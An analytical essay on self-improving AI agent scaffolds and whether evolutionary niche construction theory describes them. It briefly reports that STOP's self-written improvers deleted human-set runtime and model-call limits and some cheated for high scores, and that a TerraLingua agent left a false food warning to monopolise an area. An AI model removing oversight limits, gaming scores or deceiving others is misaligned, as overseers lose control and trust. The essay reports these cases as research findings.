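A scaffold that helps with unfamiliar tasks is less likely to depend on quirks of a benchmark. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, designed their search with this in mind. They started with a short program, the *improver*, that asks GPT-4 for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. Let u be the scoring function for a task, s a first attempt at it and L the model. The improver I returns a new solution, I(u, s, L). Its own quality is its average result over a set D of n tasks:

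û(I) = (1/n) × the sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D

An improver is itself a piece of code, and û gives it a score, so it can take itself as its task:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Each round uses the current improver to write the next improver. When GPT-4 rewrites the improver, the prompt has blanks where the task and the solution would go, so GPT-4 can't tailor the code to the task.

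The task was to work out a hidden rule from labeled ten-bit strings. Each label depends on whether a secret subset of the string's bits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers on five other problems. The table shows the largest and smallest gains on those five, along with results from the other systems. It compares the Zelikman and Zhang systems with their starting scaffolds, and the Hu and Lee systems with the best hand-designed scaffold.

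| Study | Tasks in the search | New tasks | Comparison scaffold | Discovered scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | Hidden rule with wrong labels | Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Zelikman and colleagues | Hidden rule with wrong labels | Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | School mathematics (MGSM) | More school mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.6 | 69.5 |
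| Hu and colleagues | School mathematics (MGSM) | Reading | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | School mathematics (MGSM) | Graduate science | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | Three classification datasets | Nine other datasets | 70.2 | 73.1 |

Most of these scaffolds helped with new tasks, so overfitting can't explain all of their gains. Each of Hu's figures is the best result from three transferred agents, so the figures somewhat overstate typical performance. Even so, none of the three agents beat the best hand-designed agent on science questions.

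In these tests, scaffolds developed on one task and used on another kept between 15% and 89% of the gain from a search dedicated to the new task. On reading questions, a dedicated search added 13.6 points to the best hand-designed score, and agents developed on mathematics added 6.1, or 45% as much. The SWE-bench scaffold kept 89% of the gain from a dedicated search on Polyglot, but the Polyglot scaffold kept only 15% of the gain from one on SWE-bench.

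Differences between the tasks probably explain this asymmetry. SWE-bench requires an agent to navigate a large repository and make small changes in several files, and tools that do this well are useful for other programming too. In most Polyglot exercises, the agent writes one file from scratch, so a search on Polyglot is unlikely to develop tools for large repositories. The result also makes it less likely that the SWE-bench gains came from o1's access to hidden tests, because those tests would be no use on Polyglot.

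Zhang and colleagues also ran a search using mainly Python exercises and tested the resulting scaffold on other languages, including C++. It did about as well as one from a search on all six languages, and far better than the starting agent. Scaffolds seem to transfer more easily between languages than between kinds of work.

### How good the model has to be

Zelikman and colleagues repeated their experiment with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral. The average score fell over one to three rounds of self-improvement, whereas it had risen with GPT-4. A weak model may write a worse improver, which is then used to write the next one.

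GPT-4's improvers used methods such as beam search (keeping several promising solutions at once), genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. These are standard in computer science, so a defender of the weights view can attribute them to GPT-4's training data. Zelikman and colleagues report that GPT-4 also proposed some ways of organizing calls to a model that researchers published only after its training data ended in 2021. It can't have copied those from the papers that introduced them, although it may have combined older ideas.

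Lee and colleagues think that letting a proposer explore a folder of traces became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. They tested only one proposer, so it isn't clear how much a weaker model would benefit from the same traces. Training may partly make up for a model's small size. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters, trained both to solve tasks and to edit its scaffold, performed about as well as Meta-Harness on the classification task.

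An agent can also improve its scaffold without a separate search. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that starts with only a command line and changes its scaffold while it works on a software bug. The changes are mainly to its tools, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Live-SWE-agent* reports better results than the leading hand-designed agents on SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

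This avoids the cost of a search, but it probably depends even more on the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine could use a model that broke nearly half of the agents it edited, because the system discarded the broken ones and returned to its archive. An agent that builds a faulty tool during a task has to notice the fault and repair it, or do without the tool.

### What people still write

People designed the search procedure in these experiments, although agents rewrote a lot of code within it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rule for choosing parent agents, the benchmark and the instructions to o1, which included advice to propose general tools and not to force the agent to use any particular one. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, criticize most self-improving agents for depending on fixed loops of this kind.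 They argue that an agent should also be able to judge and change how it learns, because a loop that people designed for one kind of task may not suit another.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks will get better at editing itself. This is plausible for coding agents, since editing an agent is a coding task, but an agent could become much better at reading contracts and no better at programming. *Hyperagents* (2026) drops this assumption. It puts the part that does the tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program, and lets the agent edit both. The agent can then improve how it makes improvements, even when its tasks have nothing to do with code. On the environment view, this matters because agents then build more of what produces later scaffolds.

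*SelfSearch* (2026) replaces the benchmark score in the search with a written goal for the model. GPT's goal is to produce an agent that is better at improving agents, including itself. Without a score, the search can't overfit to one, but it has to rely on the model's judgement, and GPT-5.4 was poor at recognizing the better of two skills from their text. People also have to supply other guidance. The instructions for DeepSeek include advice to check that the model can use each new tool reliably, and to avoid compulsory extra planning unless it has proved worthwhile.

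When agents can edit more of their own program, they can also remove limits that people put there. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote limits on running time and model calls into the improver's prompt. Later versions of the improver deleted these instructions, and some tried to get a high score by cheating. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver could read but was not allowed to rewrite.

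## Whether what agents build changes later models

In most of the systems described so far, agents changed what surrounded the model but not the model itself. Niche construction in the evolutionary sense also requires the altered environment to change later generations. The last part of the three-part test is whether a population evolved in response.

In Lewontin's notation, with O for the weights and E for the constructed environment, a library used by frozen weights gives

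dO/dt = 0, dE/dt = g(O, E).

Agents can change their environment by writing skills and scaffolds, but this doesn't change the weights of the model they run on. A feedback loop exists only if training makes later weights depend on what agents built, and agents running on those weights then build something different. Several experiments from 2026 show this on a small scale, with one model writing the scaffold and another training in it. For large commercial models, most of the loop is still inferred.

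### Training once the scaffold stops improving

A better scaffold can't always make up for a weak model. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a DeepSeek model with fixed weights rewrote its own scaffold. Its scores rose on several text-based games but not on NetHack, which was too hard for the model.

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change the weights too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a scaffold for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and reads the full record of that model's attempts. Claude then either rewrites the scaffold or starts a round of training, with rewards from a program that checks the answers. The training adjusts an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones. In all three reported tasks, Claude worked on the scaffold until scores stopped rising and then switched to training.

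The first task was to name which of 191 criminal charges fits a Chinese court case. The second was to write fast code for a graphics processor, scored as 1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds. The third was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | First scaffold | Best scaffold, original weights | After training | Scaffold's share of the total gain |
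|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 64% |
| Graphics code | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1% |
| Gene activity | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 80% |

The last column depends on the order of the changes. Hebbar and colleagues always improved the scaffold before training the weights, so the column shows only what training added after that improvement. They report no version that trained the weights in the first scaffold, so we can't tell whether the improved scaffold made training more effective, which is the question that matters most for feedback to later models.

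Hebbar and colleagues conclude that training teaches a model things that no scaffold edit can, but their gene-activity result casts doubt on this. The improvement after training came with two lines of code that round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones, since a cell can't contain a fractional or negative number of molecules. Claude could have put those lines in the scaffold but never proposed them. The result on graphics code is stronger evidence for their conclusion, because the running time fell from 12,483 microseconds to 1,017 after training, when many scaffold edits had barely changed it.

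The legal result probably overstates the benefit of training. Hebbar and colleagues describe each training attempt as a script run on the test cases, so the model could have adapted to those specific cases. They also warn that the scaffold and the weights are both fitted to the same checking program, and that the pair may do badly if either one changes.

In these runs, agent-built scaffolds influenced training, since the model learned from attempts it made inside them. SIA's design also allows Claude to return to working on the scaffold after training, but the reported runs changed the scaffold first and then the weights. They therefore don't show how training affects later scaffolds.

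### Alternating between scaffold and weights

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessForge*, ran both halves of the loop for three rounds, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. The Qwen model attempts tasks in the current scaffolds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the failures and edits how the scaffolds handle planning, actions and memory.
3. The system tests the new scaffolds and keeps two.
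4. For each of these, it trains an adapter on the successful attempts that the Qwen model made in that scaffold.

The next round starts from the new pairs, so the trained model's failures guide the next edits. Each round of training builds on the weights from the previous round. GPT-5.5 builds the environment and never changes, while a different model adapts to it.

The researchers also ran versions that changed only the scaffold or only the weights. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on ToolHop and SearchQA after three rounds. ToolHop questions take a chain of tool calls to answer, and SearchQA questions take several searches.

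| Version | ToolHop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | 41.0 | 34.3 |
| Training only | 46.7 | 37.0 |
| Scaffold edits only | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| Both | 52.8 | 42.0 |

Changing both the model and the scaffold gave the best results, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the two evolving together. But two independent improvements would have produced similar results, and there is little evidence that either change made the other more valuable. On ToolHop, training the model added 5.6 points with the original scaffold and only 2.6 with the evolved one. On SearchQA, it added 2.7 points with the original scaffold and 3.0 with the evolved one.

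Better evidence comes from combining the model from one round with the scaffold from another. On API-Bank, a test of calls to software services, the starting pair succeeded 69.3% of the time and the final pair 77.2%. The final scaffold averaged 71.9% with earlier versions of the model, and the final model averaged 71.1% with earlier scaffolds, both only slightly better than the starting pair. Training seems to have taught the model to work in one particular scaffold more than it improved the model in general. The percentages fit a test of 114 tasks, which would make the gap between the final pair and the mismatched pairs only six or seven tasks. Chen and colleagues also leave open whether much larger models would show the same effect.

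### When the model and scaffold don't match

*CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) calls this a "brain-body mismatch" and describes two forms. A scaffold may require behaviour the model hasn't learned, such as a new format for tool calls. A model trained to write its calls in XML will fail in a scaffold that accepts only JSON, even if it picks the right tool every time. A scaffold may also prevent a model from using an ability it already has.

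Their system therefore keeps an archive of old weights and scaffolds. After a DeepSeek model writes new scaffolds, the system looks for earlier weights that suit them, or merges several sets of weights, and then trains the result on its own successful attempts. In one run on database queries, the tenth scaffold worked best with weights from the third round, even though those weights had made many interface errors in the scaffolds from rounds four to nine. A system that kept only the latest weights and scaffold would have missed this combination.

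Changing both the scaffold and the weights can produce large gains. In one benchmark, a model gets the record of a failed job involving several agents and must name the agent responsible and the step where the job went wrong. Qwen3.5-9B alone named the right agent 25.6% of the time. The best version that changed only the weights reached 47.0%, the best that changed only the scaffold reached 51.6%, and the full system, which changed both, reached 70.8%. But changing only the weights worked better for naming the step, with 38.4% against 28.9% for the full system.

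Interface errors probably explain little of these differences, because they are too rare to directly cause many wrong answers. In a ten-round comparison on a related benchmark, they occurred in at most 0.22% of the full system's turns. When only the scaffold evolved, the rate was above 1% in eight of the ten rounds. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate captures only part of the mismatch, and that each evolved pair suits its own kind of task and may not help with unrelated ones.

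*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) argues that a scaffold optimized for one model comes to depend on how that model plans and acts, so training the model to imitate a stronger one can make the two a worse match. The paper recommends correcting the weaker model in situations it reaches by itself. *VACE* (2026) describes a related precaution of accepting a scaffold edit only after testing it with the current weights. According to *HarnessX* (2026), leaving the scaffold unchanged also limits training, because a model can't practise a new ability if its scaffold never gives it the tools or information to use it.

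In all these experiments, researchers supplied the tasks and tests and chose to train the model after scaffold edits. The results show that training can adapt a model's weights to a scaffold that an agent built, and that later scaffold edits can reflect the adapted weights. They don't show that this happens when nobody sets out to produce it.

### A world of notes

Agents can also affect their successors without training, by leaving things for them to read. *TerraLingua* (2026), from researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulation built to study this. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must find food to survive. No agent lives longer than 100 steps. An agent with enough energy can produce a child, which inherits its parent's personality traits, such as openness and dominance, with random changes. Agents can also send each other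 messages and give or steal energy.

Agents can also leave written notes, called artifacts. These can outlast their writers, and later agents can read, edit, carry or destroy them. Some notes recorded where to find food. Others contained rules, such as an order for everyone to report to a "command hub". Other agents responded to that order with manifestos for independence. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south so that it could have the area to itself.

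To measure whether notes build on one another, the researchers had Claude models read the logs after each run. For each new note, Claude looked at what the agent that wrote it had seen and remembered, and judged which earlier notes it reused, modified or referred to. A note's *lineage depth* is the length of the longest chain from it back to a note with no ancestor. One chain began with records of first meetings and led to proposals for working together, then to a protocol for sharing energy and a detailed plan that drew on other agents' food maps.

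The researchers ran the core version of the world and seven variations, five times each. The table covers the core version and five of the variations. It shows how long populations lasted, up to a limit of 3,000 steps, and how many notes each agent wrote on average.

| Version | Difference from the core version | Steps survived | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None (food is scarce and agents get little guidance) | 1,671 | 5.3 |
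| Inert notes | Agents can't see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No motivation | Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food and long memory | 419 | 3.7 |
| Creative | Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

Lineages were deepest in the core version, where the longest chain in a run averaged 175. It averaged 102 when food was abundant, and lineages stayed shallow when agents couldn't see existing notes. The researchers conclude that notes accumulate when agents can read them, have a reason to write them and survive long enough to build on them.

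Survival time explains part of this. Core populations lasted four times as long as those with abundant food, so their chains had more time to grow. Depth divided by survival time is about 10 links per 100 steps in the core version and 24 with abundant food, which reverses the order. But survival time can't explain the result for inert notes, because those populations lasted longest. The design nearly guaranteed that result, since agents can hardly build on notes they can't read. It is still a useful check on Claude's judgements, which would be suspect if Claude had found long lineages there too.

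The exact depths are much less certain, because Claude has to judge many links correctly to get a long chain right. If each link had an independent 99% chance of being right, a chain of 175 links would have only a 17% chance of containing no errors.

The survival figures also give no evidence that notes made populations more successful. Agents with inert notes lasted longer, and the researchers think this is because they had less to read and think about. Readable notes did seem to affect how agents treated one another, since aggression was highest and sharing less common when agents couldn't see existing notes.

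*TerraLingua* compares this to niche construction, but every agent in every generation ran on the same DeepSeek weights. Later agents acted differently because they had different things to read, not because the model had changed. The population could evolve in response to the notes only through inherited personality traits. For instance, shared food maps might favour agents that cooperate. Lineage depth can't detect this because it tracks texts, not traits. A test would have to compare which traits spread when agents can read the notes and when they can't.

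### Commercial models

AI companies have the products and training runs needed for a much larger loop. They could train a new model inside the scaffold their customers use, and on code that earlier agents wrote. Parts of this are documented, but the parts that matter most for the environment view are inferences.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers train models for features of the scaffold | Documented. OpenAI says that it uses compaction in training as well as in its products, and Robbes and colleagues note that developers train models to write structured tool calls. |
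| Agents built those features | Inferred. OpenAI's statement is about how its models run, not about who wrote the software. |
| Agents write code that people keep | Documented. Robbes and colleagues studied their use in projects on GitHub. |
| Later models train on that code | Likely, since developers train on public code, but they may filter it. |
| The training changes what later models can do or build | Plausible. A test would need similar models trained with and without the agents' work. |

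SkillsBench found larger gains from skills in each company's own product. This fits the idea that training ties a model to its developer's scaffold, though the difference may be partly luck. Engineers also adjust a scaffold to suit a model, which would produce the same pattern without any effect on the weights.

The experiments with small models make an effect on commercial models more plausible, but they don't show how large it would be. Chen and colleagues, like Su and colleagues, trained only on attempts that had passed a test. Agent-written code in a public repository has usually had some checking, but a model trained on it may still learn agents' mistakes along with their improvements. Such code also makes up an unknown share of a commercial model's training data, whereas in the experiments every training example came from the scaffold under study.

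### When the scaffold changes after training

Even if developers train a model in their own scaffold, the scaffold will soon change, so the model has to work with tools and skills that didn't exist when its training ended.

*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, one on office software and one on a wide range of computer work. The scaffold grows in three to six stages, gaining either tools, skills or specialist agents that a lead agent can delegate to. The most commonly needed additions come first. Each task enters at the first stage that has everything it requires, and stays in for all later stages. People supply the additions and the weights never change, so the benchmark measures how well agents adjust to a changing environment, not whether they can build one.

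Agents often got worse at tasks they could do earlier, although nothing they needed had gone. The reported falls on earlier tasks were 12.1% as tools accumulated, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for specialist agents. Yet the overall pass rates mostly held steady or rose when agents had the whole collection instead of only what a task required:

| What grows | Tasks | Only what the task needs | Whole collection |
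|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Office software | 26.0% | 30.2% |
| Tools | Computer work | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Skills | Office software | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Skills | Computer work | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Specialist agents | Office software | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Specialist agents | Computer work | 5.3% | 4.2% |

The table compares the whole collection with the minimum for each task, while the falls compare scores on the same tasks at earlier and later stages. An agent may do best with somewhat more than the minimum and then score lower as the collection keeps growing. The falls are also relative to earlier scores, so when agents pass fewer than one task in ten, losing a few tasks is a large fall. The clearest drawback of a bigger collection was token use, which rose from 27 million to 76 million for tools on the office tasks.

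Ke and colleagues also let agents save notes, revise their instructions or rewrite their own scaffolds between stages. On the office tasks with tools, the best note-keeping method raised the pass rate from 30.2% to 38.6%, but on the computer work it lowered the rate from 12.2% to 10.1%. What an agent writes at one stage can hurt its performance at the next. Meta-Harness, for example, improved results on older tasks as tools accumulated, but on the computer work it made agents worse at the newly added ones.

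Models on the benchmark also differed widely in how much they used the available skills. Systems running on GPT-5 used almost none, while Codex with the newer GPT-5.5 used 82%. OpenAI may have trained the newer model to work with skills, which could explain the gap. But revised instructions alone raised GPT-5's share to 31%, and GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5 in many other ways.

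## Which biological description fits

An agent that writes a skill can be compared to a beaver that builds a dam, but biologists disagree about how to describe the dam. Some treat it as an effect of the beaver's genes, much like its teeth. Others treat it as part of the environment in which later beavers evolve. The choice affects what we should expect of AI agents, such as whether a skill should help the model that wrote it more than it helps other models. The comparison is harder to apply when a search rewrites a scaffold and passes the new version on, because the scaffold then looks more like the beaver's genes than its dam.

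### The extended phenotype

The idea that the dam belongs with the genes comes from Richard Dawkins's 1982 book *The Extended Phenotype*. Beavers carry different *alleles*, or versions of the same gene. If one allele leads to better dams, and beavers with better dams leave more offspring, that allele spreads. The dam therefore evolves like any other beaver trait, even though it is outside the body. In 2004, Dawkins limited the term "extended phenotype" to effects that could be adaptations benefiting the alleles that make them vary.

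In an AI agent, the weights would correspond to the alleles. For the analogy to hold, different weights would have to produce different skills, and those differences would have to affect which weights people keep using and copying. Huang and colleagues found that models do write skills of different quality. But GPT-4's weights stayed the same however well Voyager's furnace function worked, and no other weights were competing to replace them.

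A market for models could supply the competition. If customers preferred a model because it wrote good skills, its developer might build the next model from it, and skill writing would spread much as dam building does. But the skills would have to help the model that wrote them more than its rivals, and skills stored in a folder that any model can open are poorly suited to that. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, models gained about as much from other models' skills as from their own.

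Wells, in *The extended phenotype(s)*, contrasts this with niche construction theory, which places an animal's artefacts in its environment, where they can exert selection on the builder and its descendants. Odling-Smee and Laland (2012), in *Ecological Inheritance and Cultural Inheritance*, list several things that they think the extended phenotype leaves out:

- A dam affects other beaver traits and distant descendants, not just the alleles for building it.
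- By-products such as detritus can matter even if no gene benefits from them.
- People build almost everything, from ditches to cities, using knowledge they have learned.
- Many artefacts are joint work. Several species may churn up the same sediment, for example.

At least two of these omissions matter for agents. A skill that records which actions a simulator rejects contains something the agent learned, so it isn't an effect of the weights alone. By-products can also be more useful than deliberate notes, as in Meta-Harness, where raw traces helped the proposer far more than written summaries did.

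Niche construction covers everything on the list. A dam can be both niche construction and an extended phenotype, because *Niche Construction Theory* (Odling-Smee, Erwin and colleagues, 2013) treats extended phenotypes as the part of niche construction that consists of biological adaptations.

### The dispute over niche construction

Dawkins said that the broader term, niche construction, "should be abandoned forthwith", as quoted by Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues in *The Niche Construction Perspective*. According to Uller and Helantera (2017), niche construction hasn't entered the textbooks, and its supporters and critics have developed separate literatures, with limited and sometimes strained communication between them.

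Scott-Phillips and colleagues tried to bring the two sides together. Four sceptics drafted an article and sent it to Kevin Laland, a leading advocate of the theory, for comments. The five then turned it into a joint article that sets out both positions.

They disagree about what counts as an evolutionary process. The sceptics recognize four: mutation and migration, which supply genetic variation, and natural selection and genetic drift (chance changes in how common a gene is), which sort it. They argue that niche construction neither supplies nor sorts variation, and that it resembles a change in climate, which can alter what selection favours without being selection.

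Laland wants a wider category, covering anything that systematically biases selection. He argues that a constructed environment differs from a changing climate because information in the builders' genes or brains guides the changes, and because the state of the environment depends on how much they build.

The two sides agree that dairy farming came before the spread of alleles for digesting milk. Laland says earlier selection can't explain this, since there are no genes for dairy farming. He adds that biologists using the standard theory long had the order of events wrong. The sceptics reply that the standard theory explains the corrected order. To justify the larger claims for niche construction, they say, its advocates would need to predict something the standard theory could not explain.

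Both sides accept that biologists can study these cases without niche construction theory. Laland defends the theory on the more modest ground that it leads researchers to questions they might otherwise neglect, such as how a dam affects beavers several generations later.

The sceptics also doubt that organisms systematically improve their environments. Natural selection keeps traits that raise fitness, but the sceptics see no similar filter on what organisms do to their surroundings. Laland replies that random changes to its surroundings wouldn't keep an organism alive, so the changes it makes should help it on average in the short term. He accepts that these changes can do harm as they build up over generations.

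Agent-written skills give each side some support. Skills written from past attempts usually helped, while those written before any attempt mostly didn't. The largest gains came from EvoSkill, which tested each change before keeping it. That fits the sceptics' view that filtering matters most, though EvoSkill's design differed in other ways too.

Both sides of this dispute agree that organisms can change the selection acting on themselves and on others, so an AI example doesn't have to settle it. The hard part is showing that AI agents do this too.

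### Files as cultural inheritance

People change their surroundings mainly by using what they have learned from one another. Odling-Smee and Laland call passing on this knowledge *cultural inheritance* and treat it as one part of ecological inheritance. Books and computer records can be both cultural and ecological inheritance, whereas a beaver pond is only ecological.

They describe two channels of inheritance. The internal channel runs from a parent's cells to its offspring's during reproduction, and the external one runs through the surroundings. Both can carry information as well as matter and energy. For example, a bird's egg passes on genes and yolk through the internal channel, and people inherit books and fields through the external one. For AI models, copying the weights is closest to internal inheritance. A skill file is more like a manual than a dam, because it carries information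 through the external channel.

The way a skill spreads also looks cultural. An animal that reproduces sexually receives its genes once, from two parents, but it can receive cultural and ecological inheritance from many individuals, related or not, throughout its life. A shared skill folder works like this, since several models and people can add to it, and a rival company's model can read it. Cultural information can also be wrong, like the SkillsBench skill that presented the wrong unit of measurement as fact.

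If skills are a form of culture, the population of skill files may evolve while the weights stay fixed. Odling-Smee and Laland define *cultural selection* as collective decisions that shape what other people learn. Agents do something similar when they retrieve some skills and ignore others, revise skills, or merge duplicates.

Culture can also affect how individuals develop without selecting among them. Odling-Smee and colleagues cite macaques whose piles of stone tools influence how the monkeys learn to use tools. Training a model inside an agent-built scaffold is more like this than like natural selection, because it adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among many.

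### When the scaffold is what evolves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new scaffold is an edited copy of its parent, and scaffolds with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The population therefore has variation, inheritance and selection, the three things evolution by natural selection requires. The weights that run the scaffolds don't change. So the scaffold resembles a genome, and the weights and the benchmark are the environment it adapts to.

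*Niche construction* usually covers several kinds of change that *How Individualized Niches Arise* separates. An individual can alter its environment, move to a different one, or change itself to suit the one it has. Which of these describes an agent that rewrites its scaffold depends on where we draw the boundary:

| What counts as the individual | What rewriting the scaffold is |
|---|---|
| The weights | A change to the environment |
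| The weights and the scaffold together | A change to the individual |
| The scaffold | A mutation |

Biologists have trouble with this boundary too. Odling-Smee and Laland count the gut bacteria that babies get from their mothers as ecological inheritance, even though the bacteria live inside the body.

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a better description of an evolving scaffold. A bacterium is a *simple reproducer*, because it copies itself with its own machinery. An animal is a *collective reproducer*, because its cells can also reproduce. A virus is a *scaffolded reproducer*, because it needs a cell's machinery to copy it. Godfrey-Smith's term "scaffolded" is unrelated to an agent's scaffold, but the description fits the code in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can't rewrite itself until a model runs it.

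Some writing on AI extends the idea from reproduction to agency. A *scaffolded agent* would be something like a goal that can do nothing until there is machinery to pursue it. A skill file might qualify, since it sets out what to do and needs a model to do it. A shopping list might also qualify, so the extension is too loose to add much to the description of skills as culture.

The comparison with viruses is more useful for scaffolds, because scaffolds also differ in how many hosts they can use. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench scaffold helped all three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Its Polyglot scaffold was more like a virus adapted to one host, since it evolved with o3-mini and helped o3-mini but made little difference to two Claude models.

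A scaffold can also affect its descendants without changing the selection on them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, new agents more often kept the ability to edit code when evolving agents made the edits than when the starting agent made all of them. The improved editing tools are part of the inherited code, so they are like genes that help a cell repair its DNA. Meta-Harness's traces are outside the scaffold, but they also affect which candidates the proposer writes without changing how the program scores them.

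Ramsey and Fábregas-Tejeda argue that organisms can play an active part in their species' evolution without changing the selection on it. They count nine forms of niche construction, so the traces could qualify under a broad enough definition, but not if a niche consists only of selection pressures.

### Papers that apply the term to AI

The idea of niche construction is used loosely in the papers that apply it to AI. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI develops through long quiet periods interrupted by sudden change. They extend the analogy to niche construction when discussing developments in early 2026, including coordination among many agents and the use of agents in the physical world.

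Their mathematics describes how institutions choose among AI systems. The fitness of a system θ in a setting ε, such as a country or a type of institution, is

F(θ, ε) = w(ε) · f(θ, ε)

Here f lists the system's scores for capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local requirements, and w lists the setting's weight for each. In the paper's example, a regulated financial company in the European Union puts a weight of 0.35 on trust and 0.30 on compliance, while a Silicon Valley startup puts 0.45 on capability and 0.30 on affordability.

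This at least specifies what does the selecting, which many comparisons with evolution leave vague. But the function doesn't make w depend on what AI systems have built. It has the same form as the conventional account that Lewontin criticized, in which the environment follows its own laws. For this to be niche construction, the weights in w would have to change as agents' work accumulated. For instance, a company with thousands of stored skills might start to care more about whether a new model can use them.

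*Scale-free Niche Construction* applies the term well beyond evolution, with examples from robotics, psychology and AI. It describes how agents use their surroundings as a scratchpad that serves as long-term memory and takes over some of their planning and problem solving. Voyager's library easily fits this description, and so does Otto's notebook. Used this broadly, the term means much the same as externalization.

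The sceptics make a similar complaint about biology. On the broadest definition, the warm air around a mammal's body is niche construction, and so is the effect of its corpse on the soil. Laland defends a broad definition because changes that seem trivial can have large effects, but he would use the label only where it leads to new insights. By that standard, a notebook should be called a niche only if doing so helps us see an effect on later agents that we would miss if we called it "memory" or a "tool".

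### Applying the three-part test

The table below applies the three-part test from *Under niche construction*. Some biologists call a case niche construction when it meets only the first two criteria, but Odling-Smee and Laland also require the third, an evolutionary response. *Operational definition of niche construction*, a page on the proponents' website, also requires the response to be detectable and caused by the builder's changes.

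| Question | Voyager-style library | Darwin Gödel Machine archive | Shared skill folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the building? | GPT-4, with fixed weights | Scaffolds, run by a model | Several models, often with people |
| Is there a significant, lasting change to the environment? | Yes, a growing set of functions | Yes, if the saved agents count as environment | Yes, if agents write or edit the files |
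| Does the change affect selection? | Not on the weights, though old functions affect which new ones work | Slightly, because saved agents compete to be parents | Possibly, if users choose models that work well with the folder |
| Does a recipient population evolve as a result? | No | Scaffolds evolve, but mainly in response to the benchmark | Not shown |
| Closest description | Memory, or cultural inheritance once another agent uses it | Evolving scaffolded reproducers | Cultural inheritance |

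Voyager has construction without evolution, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has evolution with very little niche construction.

According to Odling-Smee and colleagues, a change to the environment may have no evolutionary effect if it disappears too quickly, if other processes overwhelm it, or if the recipients have no genetic variation for selection to act on. Voyager's library lacks that variation among its recipients, because every copy of GPT-4 that Voyager used had the same weights. The stored functions do vary, and an old function such as craftFurnace can determine whether a new one passes its check. But Voyager doesn't make altered copies of successful functions and have them compete, so the functions are at most a weak example of an evolving population.

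The archive has plenty of variation. Each saved agent slightly changes the odds that others will become parents, but people fixed the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents. It seems more natural to treat the archive as the population, in which case it isn't an altered environment.

A shared skill folder could affect selection even if no one trains a model on it. The skills in SkillsBench reversed the ranking of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM 5.1, so a company that chose by pass rate alone would pick Gemini without the skills and GLM with them. People wrote or chose those skills, so this shows only how a folder built by agents could change which model a company uses.

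The folder also has to help some models more than others. Trappes (2021) notes that the evolutionary niche can differ from the ecological one when a resource is so plentiful that it limits no organism. A folder that every model could use equally well would be such a resource. Agents might depend on it every day, but it would not be a reason to choose one model over another.

Su and colleagues' *CoEvo-RSI* comes closer to passing than any of the three systems in the table. The weights in its archive vary, and scaffolds written by a different model determine which weights do best. In niche construction, the builder and the recipient can be different species, so using two models isn't a problem. But the researchers designed the whole procedure to match weights to scaffolds, which makes it more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild.

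### Predictions that could tell the descriptions apart

The descriptions differ on what should happen to harmful skills. If skills are extended phenotypes, weights that write harmful ones should lose out to weights that don't. Niche construction allows builders to harm themselves. *Dark Side of Niche Construction* examines this kind of harm, including cases where effects on different time scales conflict. Ke and colleagues found something like this when notes from one stage hurt an agent's performance at the next. Voyager also kept a faulty function for making planks in its library after the function passed Voyager's check. Neither case rules out the extended phenotype, because there was no competition between weights that could have removed the ones writing harmful skills.

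Niche construction also predicts delays. Suppose that developers train each new model on files from the last four generations of agents, in equal shares. Agents that have always written short skills then switch to long ones. After one generation of long skills, three-quarters of the training files are still short, and the short files disappear only after four. If the files shape what models learn to write, the old habit could persist well after the reason for it has gone. The extended phenotype predicts no such delay, because it leaves out the effect of old artefacts on later generations. To test this, researchers would need to change what agents write and then follow several generations of models.

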